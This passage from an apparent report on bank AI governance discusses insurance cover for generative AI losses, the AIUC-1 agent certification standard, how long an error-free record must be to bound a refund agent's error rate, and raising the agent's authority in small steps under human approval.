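A firm can pay an insurer to bear part of the remaining risk, if it can find cover. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps. Few people used such systems in 2021, so the growth rate is a poor guide to how likely any one firm is to be sued.

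Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses to their general liability policies to exclude claims arising from generative AI. Verisk, whose wording many insurers use, wrote the clauses. They are optional, so two firms with similar policies may have different cover. General liability insurance mainly covers injuries, damaged property and harms such as defamation, so it would probably not pay for mistaken refunds even without the exclusion. The bank would have to check whether the wording about an employee's error or theft in its professional liability and crime policies applies to software.

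Some specialist insurers cover agents directly and want evidence that the agent is safe. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that arranges such insurance, launched a standard called AIUC-1 in 2025. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. To be certified, a firm needs an independent audit, and outside testers must repeat certain tests at least every three months, including tests of whether the agent uses tools it should not. An organisation that sells both insurance and a standard has reason to keep the standard strict, because it may share the losses, but it also has reason to certify many customers.

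A vendor's certificate would not replace the bank's own entry in the register. The agent may have passed its tests with a $50 limit and no access to customer accounts, while the bank gives it a $100 limit and full access. Insurance suits rare, large losses better than frequent, small ones. With a $25,000 deductible, the bank would pay for every $10,000 incident in full, and the head of card services would still have to explain each one to the board.

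### Approval in advance or authority that grows

Model-risk guidance puts most scrutiny before first use, but lets a bank with an urgent need start earlier under tighter limits. Singapore's framework also calls for testing before release, but puts more weight on gradual rollout. Dayos will reconsider whether its agent can take on some high-risk work as safeguards improve.

The rarer the failure a bank worries about, the longer the error-free record it needs. If an agent makes no errors in n independent decisions, the bank can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/n. After 300 refunds without an error, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the bank needs 30,000 error-free refunds, which takes 15 days at 2,000 a day. If the agent also closed ten accounts a month, reaching the same confidence about closures would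 take 250 years.

A record includes only the errors that somebody found. If staff check 60 refunds a day, the bank has 900 checked decisions after 15 days, not 30,000. Even if none of the 900 was wrong, the bank can claim only that the error rate is below about one in 300. Agents' errors also tend to cluster, so two weeks without one may mean only that the situation that causes them has not come up yet.

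Good performance at one level of authority is also weak evidence of how an agent will perform at the next. Few criminals will study an agent that can refund $100, but many more might if it could refund $5,000. A new version of the model can also change the agent's behaviour overnight, while a clerk with ten good years rarely changes so suddenly. After such an update, the bank should therefore return the agent to its earlier limits until it has passed the tests again.

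Approval in advance has the opposite weakness. Reviewers have to imagine failures they have not seen, and a bank that waits until they have thought of every one will never start. For the refund agent, the bank can combine the two approaches. Before the first refund, it approves the permitted acts, the limits and the means of stopping the agent. It then raises the refund limit in small steps as the number of checked decisions grows. A person should keep approving account closures, because they happen too rarely for a record to prove much and a customer may miss a rent payment before the bank reopens the account.
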